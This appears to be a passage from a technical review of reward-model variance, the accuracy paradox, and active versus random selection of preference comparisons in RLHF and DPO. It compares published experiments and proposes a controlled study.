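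Rescaling doesn't help when the policy almost never gives the good response. Suppose that response has a probability of 0.001 and a score of 1, and every other response scores 0. The reward variance is then about 0.001. If training samples two responses per prompt, their scores are equal 99.8% of the time, and rescaling a difference of zero still gives zero. *RAGEN-2* (2026) describes a similar condition in training AI agents, where nearly constant rewards make an agent's attempts at a task hard to tell apart.

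Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that higher variance, though helpful when it separates better responses from worse ones, is harmful when it separates equally good ones. Their example is a prompt asking for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, which has several correct answers. One popular reward model gave Novak Djokovic a score of −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3, slightly below the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, who did not win. A policy trained on these scores learns to prefer some correct answers to others for no good reason.

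Their remedy is to estimate how uncertain the reward model is about each score, group responses whose scores are too close to separate, and give each group a single reward. In tests on instruction following and mathematics, training on the grouped rewards was never significantly worse than training on the original scores and was often much better. *ReDit* (2025) recommends nearly the opposite, adding variation to rewards that are accurate but take only a few values, so that training moves faster. Both recommendations can be right, because *ReDit* starts with rewards that make too few distinctions rather than too many.

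### The accuracy paradox

A year before, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that the best language models came from reward models of moderate accuracy rather than the most accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored the answers' relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers stopped reward-model training at different points to get accuracies from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. The result held for all three qualities and all three sizes of T5.

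The evidence comes from one dataset, one family of language models and one design of reward model, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The judges were also reward models, with accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71%, barely higher than those of the most accurate models under test. A policy could therefore come first partly because of a judge's errors. The search also covered many reward models and stages of training, so the winner would often fall below the top of the accuracy range by chance alone.

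Reward variance explains these results only in part. For relevance and completeness, the rewards from the model that led to the best policy varied more than those from the most accurate model, but for factuality they varied less. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate models overfitted. The experiments of Razin and colleagues, the closest thing to a later replication, support the claim that accuracy is not enough, but not the claim that moderate accuracy is best.

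*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why a less accurate reward can work better. Policy gradient changes the probabilities of likely responses faster than those of unlikely ones, so a mediocre response can gain probability at the expense of a better one. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and starts at 1% probability, a mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and starts at 30%, and all other responses have a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.25. In a tabular policy, the slope is 0.01 · 0.75 = 0.0075 for the best response and 0.3 · 0.55 = 0.165 for the mediocre one, which is 22 times as large.

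Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall near a mediocre response for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model wrongly scores that response at 0, training pushes the policy only toward the best response, which it can then reach sooner. But the policy misses the quick improvement from 0.25 to about 0.8, so the error helps only if training lasts long enough. The proofs cover a single prompt and a simple kind of policy, but they also tested measures of accuracy that count harmful mistakes more heavily. These usually predicted the results of language-model training better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

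Other findings limit how broadly the paradox should be applied. Some researchers report that reinforcement learning works even with quite inaccurate rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds that this happens when the pretrained model can already do the task if given several attempts. On harder tasks, training with inaccurate rewards produces little learning, while standard methods still work.

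### Choosing prompts by preference variance

If some prompts give little training signal, a designer could save answers by not asking about them. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, develop this idea for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model first. For each prompt, they sample five responses from the policy and use an existing reward model to predict the preference in every pair. The *preference variance* is

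Var[P(y₁ over y₂)]

The calculation includes both orders of each pair, so the mean is 0.5 and the variance lies between 0 and 0.25. For the three responses in the earlier example, the variance is 0.084 when the gaps are 1 and 0.000013 when they are 0.01.

Guo and colleagues derive an upper limit on the size of a prompt's DPO update, proportional to the cube root of the preference variance. They calculate this variance from the preferences implied by the policy, which are all 0.5 at the start of DPO because the policy has not yet changed. The variance and the limit are therefore zero, yet labelled comparisons do change the policy then, so the limit can't hold for arbitrary labels. A second version of the limit uses preferences from the external reward model, but adds error terms that can be large. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theory is.

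They trained each policy on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. A reward model labelled the pairs of answers. The table shows length-corrected win rates, in percent, on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chatbot answers.

| Policy and prompts | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
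| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The highest half scored best in every row, beating the random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points. It also scored best in all four cases on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, but there the lowest half beat the random half twice.

In another experiment, Guo and colleagues trained on what they describe as UltraFeedback's human annotations. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest preference variance gave a length-corrected win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for training on all of them. The main comparison doesn't include training on a random 10% of prompts, so part of the gain could come from training for fewer steps rather than from the choice of prompts.

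*MMR1* (2025) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. It proves that, for a basic policy-gradient method, the expected improvement from a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. Improvement is measured by the reward model's score, so the result doesn't establish whether that score is right.

Preference variance and information gain can favour opposite prompts. Preference variance is highest when the reward model is nearly certain which response in each pair is better. If it gives one response a 0.95 probability of being preferred, the person's answer has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the comparison can give a strong training signal while adding very little information. The two measures agree when several plausible reward models each predict a large difference in reward but disagree about which response is better. A person's answer then resolves the disagreement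 and leaves a large difference in reward to train on.

### Whether the training method should affect the questions

A policy-focused criterion can identify the best policy and still produce a reward model that is slow to optimise. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a long corridor, and the person's answers establish which end is better but reveal nothing about the cells in between. The best policy is clear, but a robot that moves at random will rarely reach either end, so policy gradient gets little reward signal to learn from. Rewards for progress along the way could speed up training without changing the best policy, as potential-based shaping does. IDRL's criterion assigns no value to an answer that only makes training faster. Reward-focused criteria don't either, but they may still produce some of these answers because they select questions about the whole corridor.

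To account for this, the system could include the training method in the value of information:

value(q) = E[mean return of the trained policy after the answer to q] − mean return of the trained policy now

The trained policy here is the one that the available training would produce, not the best one in principle. A question's value could therefore change with the starting policy or the length of the training run. Like the ordinary value of information, this value would take a lot of computation to calculate exactly, so a practical system would need a shortcut, such as a bonus for reward variance.

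The results for Pythia-2.8B suggest a simpler approach, which is to ask about the policy's own responses without using a scoring rule to choose among them. Taking all the comparisons from those responses instead of the dataset doubled the reward variance, from 0.31 to 0.63, and raised accuracy on those responses from 59% to 66%. The variance hardly changed when the policy had already trained on responses from the same dataset, because the two sources of responses were more alike. On-policy questions may therefore help training as well as provide relevant information.

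A good reply is that slow training is a problem with the training, not with the questions. The reward model with gaps of 0.01 already has the correct ranking, so no further answer could improve it. A designer can rescale the scores, add shaping, train for longer, or use *best-of-N* sampling, which outputs the highest-scoring of N responses. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, whatever its variance. On this view, the system should choose questions for the information they provide and leave the speed of training to whoever trains the policy.

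The reply is right when the small gaps are estimated precisely. If the estimated difference between two responses is 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.001, multiplying by 100 gives a clear signal of 1 ± 0.1. But uncertainty also makes gaps small, because the system trains on mean rewards. After a single answer in the kitchen and study example, the gap between the means was only 0.46, though the true gap was known to be 1. If the estimated difference is 0.01 with a standard deviation of 1, rescaling gives 1 ± 100, and only more answers can provide a reliable signal.

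An experiment could settle how much this matters. Researchers would collect the same number of answers with each of several acquisition functions, then train policies on each set of answers with different methods, such as short and long policy-gradient runs, runs with rescaled rewards, and best-of-N. If the same acquisition function led to the lowest regret with every training method, the system could ignore the training method when it chooses questions. The reply would fail if the best acquisition function depended on the training method. Razin and colleagues varied the reward model and Guo and colleagues varied the prompts, but neither experiment varied both the acquisition function and the training method together.

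## Whether choosing comparisons beats random choice in language models

For a language model that answers single prompts, the prompt is the state and the response is the action. Each answer ends the episode, so visitation frequencies reduce to probabilities. If prompt x makes up a share d(x) of what users send, and the policy gives response y with probability π(y | x), the policy's return is

G(π) = Σₓ d(x) · Σ_y π(y | x) · r(x, y)

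As with the robot's routes, only responses that one policy gives more often than another affect the difference between their returns.

### How far random pairs already focus on the policy

A common way to collect comparisons is to sample two responses from the model in training and ask a person which is better. Suppose the current policy answers a prompt with A 50% of the time, B 45% and C 5%, and almost never gives D. If pairs are sampled at random and identical ones discarded, 83% of the remaining pairs compare A with B, and almost none include D. Random on-policy pairs are therefore already partly policy-focused, because most of them compare responses that strongly affect the policy's return. Hu and colleagues found a similar benefit in simulated control.

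Random pairs are drawn from the responses the policy tends to produce, regardless of which comparisons are still uncertain. The system therefore keeps comparing responses A and B after the answers have established that A is better, until training makes one of them rare. If the best response is D, which the policy rarely produces, the comparisons will probably never reveal it. A good scoring rule could improve on random pairs in both respects.

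Selecting prompts can save fewer questions, because a chatbot can't choose which prompts it receives. Similarly, the robot in Bajgar and colleagues' 8 × 8 grid could start anywhere, and policy-focused questions gave it no clear advantage.

### The case for random selection

The best evidence that selection adds little comes from Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They compared an active selection rule with random selection in online direct preference optimisation. "Online" means that the system collects comparisons of the current policy's responses throughout training. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the DPO loss is

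loss = −ln σ( β · [ ln(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here π₀ is the starting policy, and the Bradley-Terry model uses σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) to turn a reward difference into a probability. The quantity β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) replaces the reward, so the policy contains an *implicit reward model*. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving that of the other raises the predicted preference from 50% to 53% and lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.63.

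The active rule first keeps the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy. Among the pairs of responses to those prompts, it then picks the ones that differ most in implicit reward. Random selection draws from the same kind of pool and uses the same number of labels.

Oh and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following. Other models, ranging from a small, easily fooled reward model to three versions of GPT-5, judged responses in place of people. The main measure was the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained policy's response to the starting policy's. Each result is an average of three runs.

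Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. In four of the other ten, the active rule led by at most 2 percentage points. In the remaining six, the average for random selection included at least one run that had gone badly wrong. Random selection won all six comparisons that used GPT-5 judges, which are probably the most reliable:

| Policy, task and judge | Random, win rate (%) | Active, win rate (%) |
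|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 85.5 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 85.1 | 66.4 |
| Gemma 2B, harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 68.5 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions, GPT-5 | 54.7 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions, GPT-5-mini | 58.1 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions, GPT-5-nano | 53.4 | 49.1 |

With two of these judges, the policy trained on actively selected pairs did no better than the policy it started from, and the selection rule was somewhat harmful.

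### Collapses and computing time

A high win rate doesn't always mean a good policy. When Gemma 2B trained on labels from a safety reward model, its average response shrank from 206 characters to 4 after 300 steps and to nothing after 500, while its win rate rose above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

The only benefit they found from active selection was that it protected against such collapses. On the harmlessness task with the safety reward model, Gemma 2B lost 9.6 points of accuracy on average with random selection and none with the active rule. With the small reward model as judge, Gemma 2B lost 12.4 points with random selection and 0.4 with the active rule.

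The active rule did not always protect against collapse. Across all 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points six times with random selection and three times with the active rule. The large spread between runs suggests that a single collapsed run often caused the fall. With so few collapses, chance could easily explain the difference between the two methods.

The active rule also took about 20 times as long as random selection, at 181 seconds instead of 9 for one cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy. How much this matters depends on who provides the labels. If the graphics processor costs $3 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 14 cents, the same as 34 seconds of work by a person paid $15 an hour. A rule that saved even one careful human comparison per cycle could therefore be worth the computing time, but the delay is much harder to justify when another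 model provides the labels cheaply.

### Why this rule is a weak test of policy focus

The rule that Oh and colleagues tested follows *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024). Neither of the rule's two parts measures uncertainty about which policy is better.

The entropy part favours prompts that the policy answers in many different ways. A request for a poem has high entropy even if the system can predict exactly which poems people like. Muldrew and colleagues add up the log probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so longer responses also tend to raise the score.

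The reward-margin part favours pairs for which the policy's implicit reward model is most confident of the answer. Muldrew and colleagues argue that such a pair is valuable if the confidence is misplaced, because DPO then makes a large correction. The weight of a comparison in the DPO update is the probability that the model had given to the answer the person did *not* choose. Suppose the model is 88% confident that A is better. The weight is 0.88 if the person chooses B but only 0.12 if the person chooses A. If the confidence is justified, the average weight is

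0.12 · 0.88 + 0.88 · 0.12 = 0.21

A pair on which the model is undecided always has a weight of 0.5. Pairs on which it is confident have a higher average weight only if it is wrong about more than half of them. The update also depends on how much the two responses differ, so the policy can sometimes still learn more from a pair on which the model is confident. But Zhao and Jun recommend the reverse of this rule, asking about pairs whose winner is in doubt. At first, the policy is identical to the starting policy, so every implicit reward is zero and the rule can't rank the pairs.

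The result is therefore evidence against this rule, and a reason not to assume that an active rule must help. The experiment didn't include a criterion based on return differences, so it doesn't refute one. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule and no model above 7 billion parameters.

Muldrew and colleagues had reported modest gains from the same idea with models of about a billion parameters. Win rates were 1–6% higher on average than with their random baseline, which they describe as equivalent to ordinary DPO. GPT-4 chose between responses in sentiment and summarisation tasks. After each batch of labels, Muldrew and colleagues restarted from the original model and trained to convergence on all the labels so far, whereas Oh and colleagues kept updating one policy.

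### Gains over a fixed pool

Gains were larger when the system chose from existing comparisons. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) choose the prompt and pair of responses whose reward difference is most uncertain. This criterion aims to make the reward model accurate, and its practical version uses the quantity zᵀA⁻¹z from experimental design.

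In Das and colleagues' first experiment, GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of a person. A reward model trained on an actively chosen 5% of a pool of 5,000 comparisons predicted held-out preferences better than one trained on a random 40%. They then trained policies on the learned rewards, and the policy based on an actively chosen 10% of the pool beat the one based on a random 40% by 60 to 40.

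The second experiment used Gemma 2B and Anthropic's dialogue data, and the active method again won by 60 to 40, this time with equal numbers of labels. But Das and colleagues had deliberately weighted the pool toward difficult cases. Near-ties made up 56% of it, compared with about 43% of the source data, and they point out that this makes random selection more likely to do badly. The random baseline did not draw new pairs from the policy as it improved in either experiment.

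They also prove that choosing prompts at random can lead to large regret. In their example, each of N prompts has the same two responses, and the first is always better. All but one of the prompts provide information about the same reward weight, and the remaining prompt depends mostly on a different weight. If the system asks about far fewer than N prompts, it will probably miss the unusual one and learn weights that give the wrong answer for that prompt.

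The theorem measures regret on the worst prompt. With 10,000 prompts and 100 random questions, the system fails on the unusual prompt with a probability of at least 98%, and the loss there is 9.2. But the average loss over all the prompts is only 0.0009. This is a good reason to look for unusual prompts when a single failure could be serious, but it doesn't show that random selection gives poor answers on average. *ActiveDPO* (2025) raises a different objection to this line of work, which is that some of the earlier guarantees assume a linear reward, and this may not describe people's preferences between language-model responses.

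Some work evaluates only the reward model. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) selects comparisons using both uncertainty about people's preferences and the variety of the prompts, then tests how well the resulting model predicts people's choices in two summarisation datasets. Such a result can show that selection reduces the number of labels needed for reward modelling, but not that it produces a better policy.

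### Choosing prompts by the value of the best response

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, come closer to a policy-focused criterion. For each response, they estimate the probability that a person would prefer it to a typical response from the starting policy, with an upper and a lower confidence limit. The score of a prompt is

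highest upper limit among its responses − highest lower limit among its responses

The system picks the prompts with the highest scores. For each prompt, it compares the response that has the highest upper limit to another chosen at random.

The score measures uncertainty about how good the best response is, rather than about which response is best. Suppose one prompt has a response with an estimate of 0.80 ± 0.15 and others at 0.30 ± 0.05. Its score is 0.95 − 0.65 = 0.30, although the first response is clearly best. Another prompt has two responses at 0.60 ± 0.10 each. Its score is only 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, although the estimates give no reason to prefer either response. The same problem arises when a method learns a policy's whole return but only the difference from another policy matters.

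In simulations with a known reward, the method had lower regret than random selection. Mehta and colleagues also prove that its worst-case regret shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of comparisons. For language models, they tested eight combinations of three policies, the largest being Llama 3 8B, and four datasets. The baseline chose prompts and responses uniformly at random, and it was on-policy because the responses came from the policy being trained. They measured the trained policy's win rate against its starting point, which is the right measure.

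Mehta and colleagues report gains of over 13%, mostly late in training. This is the main result against the claim that on-policy sampling leaves nothing to gain from choosing comparisons. But they call their results somewhat noisy, and they lacked the resources for many repeated runs. Their method also measures uncertainty by *dropout*. When Zhou and Biyik used dropout in control tasks, selecting by information gain had no advantage over random selection. Mehta and colleagues' result is therefore worth testing again before anyone relies on it.

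### Reward uncertainty against likely winners

The most direct comparison of the two aims in a language model is *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024). For each prompt, a small model, Gemini Nano, generated 100 responses, and the system picked two to compare. A reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the person choosing between them. It gave the same answer to a repeated question only about 62% of the time.

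The learner's reward model was an ensemble of ten small networks on top of Gemini Nano. One rule, *infomax*, picks the two responses for which the networks' predicted preferences vary most. This rule is reward-focused because it picks responses regardless of how good they are. The other rule, *double Thompson sampling*, draws one network at random and picks the response it scores highest among the 100. It then draws again until a network scores a different response highest, and picks that one too. If 30 draws fail, it picks the second response at random. Both responses therefore usually have some chance of being the best.

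To test the reward models, the system generated 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts and output the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax kept collecting information that didn't help it find good responses. Random pairs took 30,000 comparisons to reach a level of performance that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many. A rule that favoured responses with high estimated rewards but ignored uncertainty did much worse than double Thompson sampling.

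This supports the policy-focused aim, but the random baseline was at a disadvantage. Its pairs came from Gemini Nano's ordinary responses, so they were on-policy for Gemini Nano but not for the evaluated policy, which output the best of 100 responses. A random pair has only about a 1 in 500 chance of containing two of the five best responses out of 100. In online training, the whole distribution of responses improves, so random pairs improve too.

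Later in 2024, *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* applied Thompson sampling to online alignment, using an uncertainty-aware reward model, and reported better sample efficiency than the baselines. Its criterion for choosing comparisons is closer to improving the policy than to making the reward model accurate.

### A tenfold saving in 2026

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) continues this work with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro again judged the comparisons in place of people. Fewer than 20,000 comparisons matched the win rate that an offline baseline, where all the pairs came from the original model, reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that the saving would be thousandfold at a million comparisons.

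The tenfold saving is for a complete training method, and selection is only one part of it. The method updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, so its questions keep up with the policy as it changes. It also uses an ensemble to represent uncertainty about the reward, and uses that uncertainty to guide the choice of responses.

Another change stabilises training. The policy learns from each pair of responses in both orders, and the two training signals normally add up to zero. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number to each signal, so training slightly raises the probability of both responses. Without this change, performance eventually dropped sharply unless they slowed training or returned to an earlier version of the policy. Stable training can therefore reduce the number of comparisons needed, even if the questions are no better.

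Asghari and colleagues also tested a version that uses the same online training but compares two responses picked at random from 16 that the current policy generates. The difference between this version and the full method is a much better measure of the effect of selection than the tenfold figure. The full method also has a different reward model, so selection may not explain the whole difference. This is a smaller concern because they report that the more complex type of network in that model did not help their other versions.

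Theoretical work has also moved towards collecting data online. Like the information-directed sampling of Qi and colleagues, *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a method that chooses data to guide exploration, and proves an upper bound on its regret. Such bounds limit how badly a method can explore, but they don't show that it beats choosing random pairs of responses from a capable model.

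### Why the results disagree

| Work | What the rule looks for | Source of the random pairs | What the experiment tested | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues | Uncertain value of the best response | Current policy | Trained policy | Gains of over 13%, with noisy results |
| Das and colleagues | Uncertain reward differences | Fixed pool | Reward model and trained policy | 5% of labels beat 40% for the reward model; policies won 60 to 40 |
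| Muldrew and colleagues | High entropy and large reward margin | Ordinary DPO | Trained policy | Gains of 1–6% on average |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Responses that could be the best | Fixed model | Best of 100 responses | About a tenth of the labels |
| Asghari and colleagues | Guided by reward uncertainty | Original model, for the headline figure | Trained policy | Under a tenth of the labels, for the whole method |
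| Oh and colleagues | High entropy and large reward margin | Current policy | Trained policy | No consistent gain |

The source of the random pairs probably explains a large part of the disagreement. The savings of roughly tenfold were all measured against random pairs from a fixed pool or a fixed model. A baseline that samples from the current policy gets some of the benefit of policy focus without extra work. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Mehta and colleagues report gains over an on-policy baseline.

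Another likely factor is how the system represents uncertainty. Double Thompson sampling draws from an ensemble of reward models, so it can distinguish a response that is probably mediocre from one that nobody has asked about. The rule that failed in 2026 can't, because its entropy measures variety in the policy's responses and its reward margin comes from a single model.

A separate reward model may also make each label more useful, because it can score responses that nobody has labelled. Asghari and colleagues train the policy on these responses too, and found that methods without a reward model were not competitive with their own. DPO has no separate reward model, so a better-chosen label doesn't bring this extra benefit.

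Oh and colleagues instead favor the explanation that modern pretrained models already produce such informative responses that any random pair is good enough. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying only the quality of pretraining, and selection did help with Gemini Nano, which was also a capable pretrained model. The number of labels may matter too, since Dwaracherla and colleagues found that the advantage of double Thompson sampling grew as the target performance rose.

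### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compares choosing pairs by return differences with choosing on-policy pairs at random, given the same number of labels and amount of compute. This test could be done without training several language models.

The system would keep a probability distribution over the last-layer weights of its reward model, as in the neural-network version of IDRL, and draw a few reward functions from it. For each drawn function r, it would reweight a set of responses that the current policy has already produced, multiplying the weight of each response y by exp(r(y)/λ). The reweighted set approximates the best policy for r under a KL penalty of strength λ. The system could then find the two reweighted policies whose difference in return is most uncertain and ask for the comparison that most reduces this uncertainty.

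Suppose the current policy has given three responses equally often, λ is 0.5, and two draws from the belief give these rewards:

| Response | Reward, draw 1 | Reward, draw 2 | Difference in probability between the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | +0.76 |
| B | 1 | 2 | −0.76 |
| C | −1 | −4 | 0.002 |

The draws differ most on B and C. B is better by 2 in one draw and by 6 in the other, so a rule that picks the most uncertain reward difference would compare those two. But C is a poor response in both draws, and neither policy would give it. The return difference depends almost entirely on A and B, so the policy-focused rule would compare them instead.

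Researchers could separate the effects of the question source and the scoring rule by testing every combination of two sources and three rules. The pairs would come from either the original model or the current policy. The system would choose among them at random, by information gain about the reward, or by information gain about the return difference. All the versions would use the same reward model and training method, so the benefits of a better ensemble or a more stable update couldn't be mistaken for the benefits of better questions.

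To equalize compute, the random versions should use the compute that selection would have taken, for example by generating more responses, scoring them with the reward model and training on them. A second test with the same number of labels but unequal compute would still be useful to anyone who pays experts for labels. In both tests, a judge that provided none of the labels should score the policies, and researchers should use benchmarks to check for collapse.

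The experiment would also need more runs than most of these studies have used. If win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, as in many of the stable runs by Oh and colleagues, it takes about 16 runs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. With only three runs per version, the true difference would have to be much larger to have the same chance of being detected.

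If return-difference selection won only when the pairs came from the original model, on-policy sampling would be enough. If it also beat both other rules on pairs from the current policy, the extra calculation would be worthwhile. If the two active rules tied and both beat random choice, selecting uncertain pairs would help, but using the policy's own responses would already focus the comparisons enough.
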